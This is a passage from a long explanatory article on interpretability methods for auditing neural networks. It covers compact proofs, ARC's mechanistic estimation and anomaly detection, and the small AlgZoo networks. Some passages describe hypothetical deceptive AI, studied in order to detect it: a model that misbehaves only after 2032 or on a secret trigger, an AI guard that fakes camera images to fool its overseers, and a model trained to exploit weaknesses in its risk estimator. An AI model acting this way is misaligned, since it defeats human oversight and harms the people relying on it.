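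So nobody has to read the string. It could contain the 40 unnamed directions and the formula that predict when an agent asks for confirmation. An auditor would only need to read the theorem and check that the program is sound. Gross sees this as a way to grade explanations written by AI. He told Filan that it is hard to know how far to trust GPT-4's labels for neurons, but that a short proof of a good bound is much harder to fake.

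Someone still has to understand the general form of the explanation. Wu and colleagues could write their program because they knew what sets of points and pairs of neurons were supposed to do. An unfamiliar kind of explanation would need a new program and a new argument that the program is sound.

### Which inputs does the theorem cover?

A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences on which the network might be wrong. Those could easily include an exception that affects one input in 10,000. Gross told Filan that researchers can focus these proofs on dangerous inputs by giving some cases more weight, because the proofs already divide the inputs into cases. The method could even show that no input of a certain kind causes a failure, though he warned that the guarantees might be much weaker.

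An auditor of a language model cares about the inputs that users will give it, and nobody can define that set formally. A fixed collection of texts can be defined precisely, but the developer can already measure the model's accuracy on it by running the model. A proof about such a collection would measure how well somebody understands the model, but the auditor would learn nothing new about its accuracy.

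### Attempts on language models

For each of these small networks, people had to devise the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a procedure that could work for any model with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared list of features. The program starts with the crosscoder's description and limits the error layer by layer:

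error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of 30 layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to about a million.

Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total input from features. The researchers raised this share to 80% by penalising such overlap when training the crosscoder, but this also increased the error of the rebuilt activations by 20%. They obtained useful guarantees for single perceptron layers but not for the whole model.

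*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves a narrower result about larger models, including GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff take a sentence, replace words with synonyms, and define a region that contains the resulting activations at one layer. They prove a limit on how badly a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct any activation in that region. At an early layer of GPT-2, they could typically guarantee that no entry of the reconstruction would be off by more than 1, which is about as much as the synonyms changed the activations. The guarantees were worse at later layers.

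Retraining an autoencoder for this purpose cut the proven error by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could only guarantee that two or three of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence would stay among the strongest. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, because replacing a single word changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Related work includes *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on extending findings about one input to nearby inputs, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on finding circuits with provable guarantees.

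AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs, but none seems to have produced a compact proof about a neural network. They could save people a lot of work, but the main obstacle for large networks may be that no short proof exists.

### Is proof too strict?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded Gross and colleagues' project but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling these interactions out would require proving that the leftover parts have no hidden structure. Mathematicians often cannot do this even in simple cases. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros.

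Gross and colleagues see the difficulty differently. They leave open whether proofs can scale, but argue that proving things about networks is hard because understanding them is hard. The experiments partly support both views. When proofs failed for the rearrangement networks, researchers often found structure that the explanation had missed. In the networks that find the largest number, what remained after the main patterns were removed looked mostly random, so further study might not have helped.

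Gross told Filan that he had not yet met a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up. He suggested training networks further to remove noise that has no function. Other noise comes from parts that are useful elsewhere, and he would try to rearrange those parts so that they interfere with each other predictably. A developer could attempt both, but an auditor who receives a finished model has to assess it as it is. Gross is also interested in proving what he can about the structured parts of a network and estimating the effect of the rest, perhaps by sampling. The result would no longer be certain, but the estimate would not have to assume that every small error pushes the result in the same direction.

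## Can a program predict a model's behaviour from an unreadable explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate what large networks will do rather than prove things about them, and it no longer aims for explanations that people can read. In its paper *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), an explanation is a string in some formal language, and it can be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program takes the explanation and the network's weights and estimates how often the network will do something, such as delete a file without asking.

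ARC's clearest success so far is with networks whose weights are random, and predicting their behaviour requires no explanation. For trained networks, most of ARC's plan is still a conjecture.

### Estimating without generalising from samples

The usual way to find out how often a model does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This doesn't work if the event is very rare. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

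10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen once. But someone who knows that it depends on three independent conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, using roughly 3 million runs in total. This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

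A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a model's average behaviour that a program deduces from the model's structure, without generalising from sampled outputs. ARC gives the example of a network that takes an n-bit input. A crude argument puts its average output at 0. The program then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the program counts only the 100 inputs it has checked and has no structural reason to change its estimate for the others. For 20-bit inputs, this is about 0.0001.

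This seems unreasonable, since most people would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. ARC answers that if it does, something in the weights causes this, and a short explanation could describe the cause. Given that explanation, the program would estimate 1.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the rule of never assuming that the behaviour you haven't seen looks like the behaviour you have. The rule is meant for models that might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

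The rule can also give better answers. In one of Winer's examples, each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. The sampling estimate of the average score is 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04. For a mechanistic estimate, we presume that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help us predict another's. We then expect the unchecked scores to add up to zero, so the estimate is 40 ÷ 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This is much better, because the true average is very close to zero. We can make this estimate without being able to prove either presumption.

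### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling at the same cost, given a suitable explanation. To state this precisely, let M be a network with parameters θ, and split its input into a context c and a remainder x. Let π be the explanation and G the program that makes the estimates. According to the matching sampling principle, every network design has a G, and every θ has a π at most a constant number of times as long as θ, such that for any ε > 0,

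average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of (variance over x of M(c, x)).

G must also be mechanistic, and it can take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 samples. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25 and the expected squared error is 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, so a typical error is 0.005. G has to do as well as this with about the same amount of computation.

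A small circuit shows how an explanation can improve a prediction. The circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 probability of outputting 1. The true probability is 1/8, because both conditions use x₂. An explanation that points out the shared input would let G correct its estimate.

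Without the context c, the answer would be a single number, the network's average output over all inputs. π could contain that number, and G could copy it out. ARC prevents this by fixing π first and then choosing c at random. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and an explanation the size of the network is too small to store all the answers. To help with a random question, it has to contain something more general about how the network works.

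However, the inequality limits only the average error over contexts. G could be badly wrong about one context in a million, so the principle is not enough for an auditor worried about a particular rare context. ARC cannot require accuracy in every context, because a context c might itself encode a complicated program that π does not explain. The principle is also not fully formal, since ARC has no definition of "mechanistic".

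### Following activations through a random network

In May 2026, ARC showed that mechanistic estimates can be more efficient than sampling for some multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks without attention heads. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. The task is to estimate the average of each output when each entry of the input is drawn from a standard bell curve.

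We can calculate a single neuron's average output without any samples. Suppose the neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and replaces negative results with zero. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The neuron's average output is then exactly 5 ÷ √(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

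Later layers are harder, because their inputs no longer follow bell curves and neurons that share inputs are correlated. Cumulant propagation keeps track of this with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The program does the following:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. The averages are 0, the variances are 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
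2. Each time the network multiplies by weights, the program calculates the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. Each time the network replaces negative values with zero, the program approximates this step with a polynomial and estimates the cumulants of the result.
4. When it reaches the output, it returns the estimated averages.

A network has too many cumulants to track them all, so the program tracks only those up to some order K. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n, the number of neurons in each layer, grows.

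Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the best version of their method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial and that the target accuracy is at least what about n² samples would give. For lower target accuracies, they proved only that their method matches sampling.

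The researchers tested the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer, where each neuron replaces negative values with zero, and checked the results against averages from 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it was usually 10 to 100 times lower, and sometimes more. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count operations rather than time, and the current code spends most of its time on minor steps that the researchers expect they can speed up.

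### Deeper networks and better sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that other people can improve on these methods. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited them to estimate the outputs of random networks by any method, including sampling. The contest platform, AIcrowd, scored entries by accuracy and the amount of computation used.

The networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's review, improved forms of sampling produced the best published results, and methods that track distributions were no longer competitive. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that started with an analytic method and switched to a sampler that scored 23 times better. Part of the improvement came from running inputs in opposite pairs, x and −x, so that some of the random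 errors cancel. The matching sampling principle compares G with plain random sampling, which is easier to beat than these improved forms.

The depth of the networks may explain this result. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows with (number of layers ÷ width)ᴷ. This ratio was 4/256 = 1/64 in their four-layer tests and 32/256 = 1/8 in the first phase, so with K = 3 the error could be 8³ = 512 times larger in the first phase. The second phase's networks are 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), so the ratio is again 1/64. In that phase, a team that tracked third-order and some fourth-order cumulants was nearly as accurate as the leading entries.

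The results for random networks show that a program can predict a network's average output without running it. But even a perfect method for these networks would not show that an unreadable explanation can help. Networks get nearly all their structure from training, so the explanation π can be empty when the weights are random. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, using a set of large tables of numbers as the explanation. ARC has not yet fully explained even very small trained networks.

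### Events too rare to sample

ARC would mainly use these estimates for low probability estimation. *Low probability estimation in language models* defines this as estimating the probability that a model's output fails some check, when that probability is too small for sampling to reveal. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests run before then might never reveal the failure, but it would be common from 2032 onwards.

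During training, ARC would search for kinds of input on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, while adjusting the model to lower the estimate.

The matching sampling principle alone is not enough for this, because a program could satisfy it by always estimating zero for rare events. If an event has probability p, the squared error of guessing zero is p², and the principle allows an error of

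ε² × p(1 − p).

An estimate of zero is therefore good enough whenever p is below about ε², that is, whenever we would not expect to see the event in 1/ε² samples. ARC also hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

Random networks provide some evidence for this. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output became 1 if it exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would require, their method had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. It beat all the alternatives they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

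In an earlier experiment with small language models, however, Gabriel Wu and Hilton found that a method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling. The ARC-inspired method extrapolated from the model's activations. Importance sampling picks inputs that make the event more likely, then corrects for having picked them. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, counts the result against ARC's approach.

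Matolcsi doubts that anyone could make such estimates for a real chatbot. An example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, replies with at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". ChatGPT could produce such a reply in a great many ways, each very unlikely, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities.

Another of Matolcsi's examples, from ARC's Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Prompts we can generate today almost certainly don't contain the factors, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small for training to use. ARC responds that the search should also cover kinds of input that nobody can generate, such as prompts containing the correct factors. This is possible in principle because a mechanistic estimate does not need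 examples, but ARC has not shown how to do it.

### An alarm for unusual reasons

All of this relies on a check that can recognise a catastrophe, and a capable model might learn to fool the check. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Normally the cameras show the diamond because it is there. But the AI system could let a thief take the diamond and feed the cameras a false picture, and they would show the same image.

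Mechanistic anomaly detection would raise an alarm whenever a good-looking output came about in an unusual way. A program would first find an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond in cases that people trust. It would then check whether the same explanation applied to each new case. Nobody would need to read the explanation. In an interview by Filan (2023), Mark Xu discussed this as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing beforehand exactly what it looks like.

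Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler versions of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models that behave differently in certain contexts. Their detectors compared a model's internal features on new inputs with those on trusted ones, and flagged large differences. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake. The results provide little evidence about whether ARC's version would work, because these detectors look for unusual activations rather than unusual explanations.

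ARC's version doesn't exist yet. Winer says that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and cannot describe how it would work. ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well.

It is difficult to decide what counts as unusual. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots, which the AI guard shoots down. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted cases, so a strict detector would raise a false alarm. Matolcsi suspects that even a new type of drill might trigger one. A more lenient detector could miss a real betrayal, because a model that behaved well in training only to gain power later might betray its users for the same underlying reason.

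One proposal from ARC is to test whether a guard is honest by deleting half of its actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. If the guard is honest, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. A dishonest guard may fake one camera's picture and not another's, because faking evidence only works if it is done completely. Matolcsi notes that this test can go wrong when the thief also attacks the cameras. An honest guard with half its actions deleted would then protect only some of the cameras, and their disagreement would make it look dishonest. ARC had no solution to this when Matolcsi wrote.

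### Who writes the explanation?

The matching sampling principle implies that a good explanation exists, but someone still has to find it. ARC's more practical version, "train and explain", pairs every training procedure with an explaining procedure that costs about as much to run. The explaining procedure records structure as training builds it into the network. This might double the cost of developing a model, which ARC considers a small expense if it avoids a catastrophe.

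Cryptography gives a reason to think that explaining a finished model can be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, studying the weights would not reveal it. Winer therefore thinks that researchers have to watch the training process. This would seriously restrict audits, because an auditor who received only the finished model could not produce the explanation. A company that had built on an old base model might have to train a new one from scratch.

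The auditor would also have to trust the explanation. Unlike a compact proof, an estimate from G could be too optimistic if the explanation is false, because ARC doesn't require G to check that π is true. For example, π might state that a network is a very unlucky case whose average output is far from what its structure suggests, and G would have to treat this as true. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary because the explaining procedure is guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness in training. This reassures a developer who has run the procedure, but an auditor would still need evidence that the developer ran it correctly. ARC has considered a version with explanations that G can check, but this would multiply G's running time by the size of θ, which is at least 7 billion for a network with 7 billion parameters.

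ARC does not yet know what these explanations should look like, but its best guess is that they will involve some form of compression. Winer points out that a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm could reproduce all of AlphaZero's weights, if we also supplied the random numbers used in training. But running it would repeat the whole training process, so a useful explanation might combine this program with longer ones that take less time to run. Winer says that ARC has no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be a bad sign.

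Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding explanations for neural networks is feasible. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi puts the chance at roughly zero.

### Facts about the world

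To estimate how often a chatbot will fail real users, ARC needs a description of what they ask. Their messages are not numbers drawn from a bell curve, and studying the chatbot cannot show, for example, how many users want help with homework.

Winer proposes learning about the world from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. Training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to deceive them, so we should not trust a sample of its behaviour. The world has not been shaped this way, unless someone has tampered with the data. For example, suppose we know that inputs follow a bell curve, and we know its spread but not its centre. We can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the model's average output for that curve. Winer expects this to be more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging the results.

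Matolcsi shows how much could depend on the description of the world. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is

(2 ÷ 10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

If they always appear together, it is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The right answer depends on how people write. ARC replies that an estimate only needs to include correlations that the model has learned. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it would make the estimates less useful for predicting everyday failures, because a model has probably not learned how often people will trigger them.

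Matolcsi's biggest worry is about which facts need explaining. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and nothing inside GPT-2 explains those events. An explanation of GPT-2 has to take some facts like this for granted. But if it could also take for granted that the model behaves well when asked to, it would be useless for safety. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could separate the facts that need explaining from those that don't.

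In 2026, Christiano replied that ARC now has a clearer answer. Explanations will assume only facts about the data, preferably simple ones such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", and will have to account for everything the model computes. They can't assume that a model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. An explanation of a chess program will also have to account for the value of a queen, which ARC was once willing to assume. G should be able to use that explanation to predict how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games.

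This answer is better than the one ARC had in 2025, and experiments could refute it. Christiano acknowledges that it also makes the task harder, because ARC now has to explain things it had hoped to leave out.

### How could anyone check the estimate?

Suppose ARC succeeds, and a program estimates that an agent has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of causing a catastrophe on any one task. Nobody can read the explanation behind this number or run enough tasks to check it.

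An auditor can check the estimated probability of a moderately rare event by using far more computation than the estimator did. Wu and colleagues used 17 billion samples to check their averages. In that many samples, an event with a probability of 1 in 57 million would occur about 300 times. But the auditor would need about 60 million times as many samples to expect to see an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ even once.

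If the auditor checks the program on more common events and trusts it equally on rare ones, they are assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones they have seen. Mechanistic estimates are supposed to avoid that assumption. A theorem about rare events in trained networks could help, but Wu and colleagues' theorem covers the average error over random networks.

A better test would be to plant rare failures. An auditor could train a model to misbehave only when a 12-digit number in the prompt matches a secret one. If the digits are random, the probability of a match is 10⁻¹², and the auditor can confirm that the trigger works by typing in the secret number. A program that had an explanation recorded during training, but not the number, should estimate the probability of misbehaviour as close to 10⁻¹². Passing this test many times would be good evidence that the program can detect planted triggers,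 but weaker evidence about failures that arise by themselves, which may be spread across the network in a more complicated way.

The auditor could also test individual steps of the calculation. If an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ comes from treating three one-in-a-million conditions as independent, then about one in a million of the inputs that meet the first condition should also meet the second. If a program can generate a few million inputs that meet the first condition, they would be enough to reveal a strong correlation between the two. This works even if the conditions have no names, as long as a program can measure them.

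These checks matter more if the developer has trained the model to lower the estimate. Such training could make the model safer, but it could also exploit weaknesses in the estimator, so that the estimator understates the model's risk. Matolcsi raises this concern about ARC's plan. An auditor could partly guard against it by keeping a different estimator that the developer never used in training, and by repeating the planted-failure tests on models trained the same way.

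## How much of a very small network has been fully explained?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) think they more or less fully understand a trained network with 32 parameters. They put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed. Both are from *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC released in January 2026. The networks do simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

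ARC released these networks during the debate about whether interpretability should still aim for complete explanations. It argues that the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The networks are small enough to inspect, since all 432 parameters would fit on a sheet of paper.

### Counting surprises

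ARC decides whether an explanation is complete by surprise accounting, which scores it with the formula

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise left after it.

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been different. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation.

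ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, and it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of them.

| Explanation | Bits within it | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time | 1 | about 106 | about 107 |
| The last gate is an OR, and it joins two halves that always give opposite answers | 23 | 0 | 23 |

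To find the last explanation, someone has to compare the two halves of the circuit. This takes 15 bits for the positions of the NOT gates, 7 for the choices between AND and OR, and 1 for the last gate.

ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour to judge whether a better explanation might exist. Roughly, if one in 2ᵏ random designs would behave this way, finding such a design takes k bits of optimisation. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is about k bits. A much higher total suggests that the explanation has missed a pattern. By this standard, even a lookup table can fully explain a network that has memorised random facts, for example, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

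The score does not depend on whether a person can understand the explanation, so it could also apply to one like the 40 unnamed directions and their formula.

### Ten parameters

The smallest network ARC describes reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten weights, and it is recurrent, meaning it reads one number at a time and updates its neurons after each. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 random pairs drawn from a bell curve.

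Let D be the network's score for the second position minus its score for the first. The network is right if D is positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger. The researchers first rescale the neurons in a way that leaves the output unchanged. They then show that the possible pairs fall into six wedge-shaped regions, and that in each region

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region.

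In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. The other two contain the pairs where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. There, the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal, and in fact they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line along which the network switches its answer is therefore slightly tilted from the line x₀ = x₁, by an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. Pairs between the two lines get the wrong answer. They form two thin wedges, on opposite sides of the origin, so

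error rate = 2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. Getting the same precision from sampling would require running the network tens of thousands of times.

The researchers count the surprise within this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions
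- about 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise is left. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, which probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal, but it did not measure the optimisation separately. Removing the four comparisons would lower the total to about 36 bits. They follow from the checks on the sizes of the weights, because in each of those regions a₀ is a₁ multiplied by a weight that the researchers had already compared with 1. A total therefore depends partly on how concisely someone has written the explanation.

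This explanation is both complete and readable. The network approximately subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign of the result. The researchers used this explanation to build by hand a version that is always right, with every weight equal to 1 or −1.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially as a network takes more steps, and ARC would not accept an explanation of this network that only checked each region one by one. The researchers instead found approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one check could replace several.

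They produced two estimates of the larger network's accuracy, one needing more computation than the other. These roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, which they had easily beaten on the ten-parameter network. They believe they more or less fully understand the larger network too, though they say this is less clear. They again built an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

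### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The network they could not fully explain has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. At 32 bits per parameter, the whole network takes 13,824 bits, so training cannot have applied more optimisation than that. An explanation that used one bit per region would exceed this limit if it covered more than 13,824 regions, and a network that updates 16 neurons ten times can have far more.

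So the researchers looked for features. They found that neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other neurons, and that each new number changes them as follows:

new neuron 2 ≈ neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 ≈ max(0, new number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Suppose that the list begins 3, 7, 5, 9, 4:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
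| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The sum is a running maximum, the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number raised it. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number, which is 9 − 4 = 5 at the end of this example.

Neurons 6 and 1 use leave-one-out maxima, the largest number so far when one number is left out. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, the 9. The largest remaining number is 7, so neuron 6 holds 7 − 4 = 3. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that, the 5, and holds 9 − 4 = 5. These features are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

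The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But they could not explain the trained network in the same way. Most of its other 11 neurons have many more connections. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built ones. The researchers' formulas are also only approximate, and the errors are larger for the more complicated neurons.

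A hand-built network shows that a method works, but the trained network might use a different one. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks and found that networks trained on the same task can perform equally well with very different internal solutions.

ARC considers its explanation incomplete because nobody can use it to calculate the trained network's 95.3% accuracy. Treating the hand-built network as a model of the trained one gives an estimate of 99%, which is 3.7 percentage points too high. Running the trained network on 33 random lists would typically give an estimate about as close.

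### Two readers try

ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate might be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and measuring the average error over the altered networks.

One reader of the announcement studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula described them well:

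neuron ≈ a × M + b × max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and a and b depend on how long ago M appeared. The formula had an R² of 0.992, which means that it accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' activations, though this was closer to 95% for some subsets. The reader called it far from a complete explanation. It did not cover most of the other neurons or show how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was, and the reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern.

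Another reader, Martin Keane, proposed a "phase wheel". As the network reads more numbers, the values of its neurons, taken together, move along a spiral. The output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position in the list, much as we read the time from the angle of a clock hand. According to Keane, a second pattern, about a quarter of the size of the first, shifts the answer from the position of the largest number to that of the second-largest.

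Jacob Hilton of ARC thought Keane was getting close, and asked whether the argument could yield a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. For that, Keane would have to derive the correlations from the weights, not just observe them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once these are known, all the steps combine into one linear formula for the network's final state. Keane was unsure whether this was what Hilton had asked for, and did not report an estimate of the accuracy.

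### What the phase wheel leaves out

Keane also found that the network was right 100% of the time when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero. Its mistakes on ordinary lists must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. But the phase wheel describes only what the network does with the largest two, so if taken as a complete account, it would predict 100% accuracy. Running the network on about 20 random lists would typically give a better estimate of its accuracy.

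To turn the phase wheel into an estimate, someone would have to calculate from the weights how far the other eight numbers push the network's final state, and how often that push is large enough to change the answer. The first reader's formula has a similar gap. Its coefficients come from observed runs of the network, so using it means assuming that the network will behave the same way on other lists.

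Both explanations may well be true, and researchers could test them by changing the angle on the wheel and checking whether the network's answer moves to the position Keane would expect. The explanations help a person see how the network usually gets the right answer, but nobody can yet use them to calculate how often it gets the wrong one. Conversely, a program might calculate an accuracy of 95.3% from the weights through thousands of steps that no person could summarise.

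### Has anyone solved it since?

Nobody seems to have published a method that meets ARC's challenge. ARC's main progress since January has been on networks with random weights, which ARC's public contest also uses. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the larger project to a proof by induction, in which the results for random networks are part of the base case. Hilton expects the remaining step, extending them to trained networks, to be much harder.

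ARC wants its work to apply to much more than lists of ten numbers. Wu and colleagues extend its conjecture about sampling to any method of estimating a quantity, such as having two chess networks play each other to estimate how often one beats the other.

### Is the standard too strict?

No explanation of the 432-parameter network has met either of ARC's two standards. The harder standard is full understanding, which requires a low enough total surprise. ARC now concentrates on the easier one, matching the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute, and says that even this would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*.

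Sampling is hard to beat for estimating the accuracy of a network this small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The estimate would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. An explanation could teach us a lot about how the network works and still give a worse estimate than sampling.

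ARC's standard is probably too strict as a definition of understanding, but it is more reasonable for an audit. An auditor wants to know when a model will fail, and this network's failures come from what the readable account leaves out.

It is less clear what we can learn about language models from these networks. ARC points out that language models can easily do the same tasks, and concludes that fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding the *AlgZoo* networks first. But a larger network might do the same task in a way that is easier to understand. The hand-built network has six more neurons than the trained one and is easier to understand and more accurate. Keane found that removing almost any neuron from the trained network badly damaged its accuracy, which suggests that the task took up nearly all of the network's capacity. A language model has more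 capacity, although training might not use it to do the task more simply.

### Impossible, or just not found?

Researchers have so far found only ordinary mathematical ideas in the 432-parameter network, including running maxima, leave-one-out maxima and a rotating angle. The hard part has been combining them and keeping track of the errors. Few people are known to have tried, and two readers made real progress in their own time, so these difficulties are weak evidence that a readable explanation is impossible.

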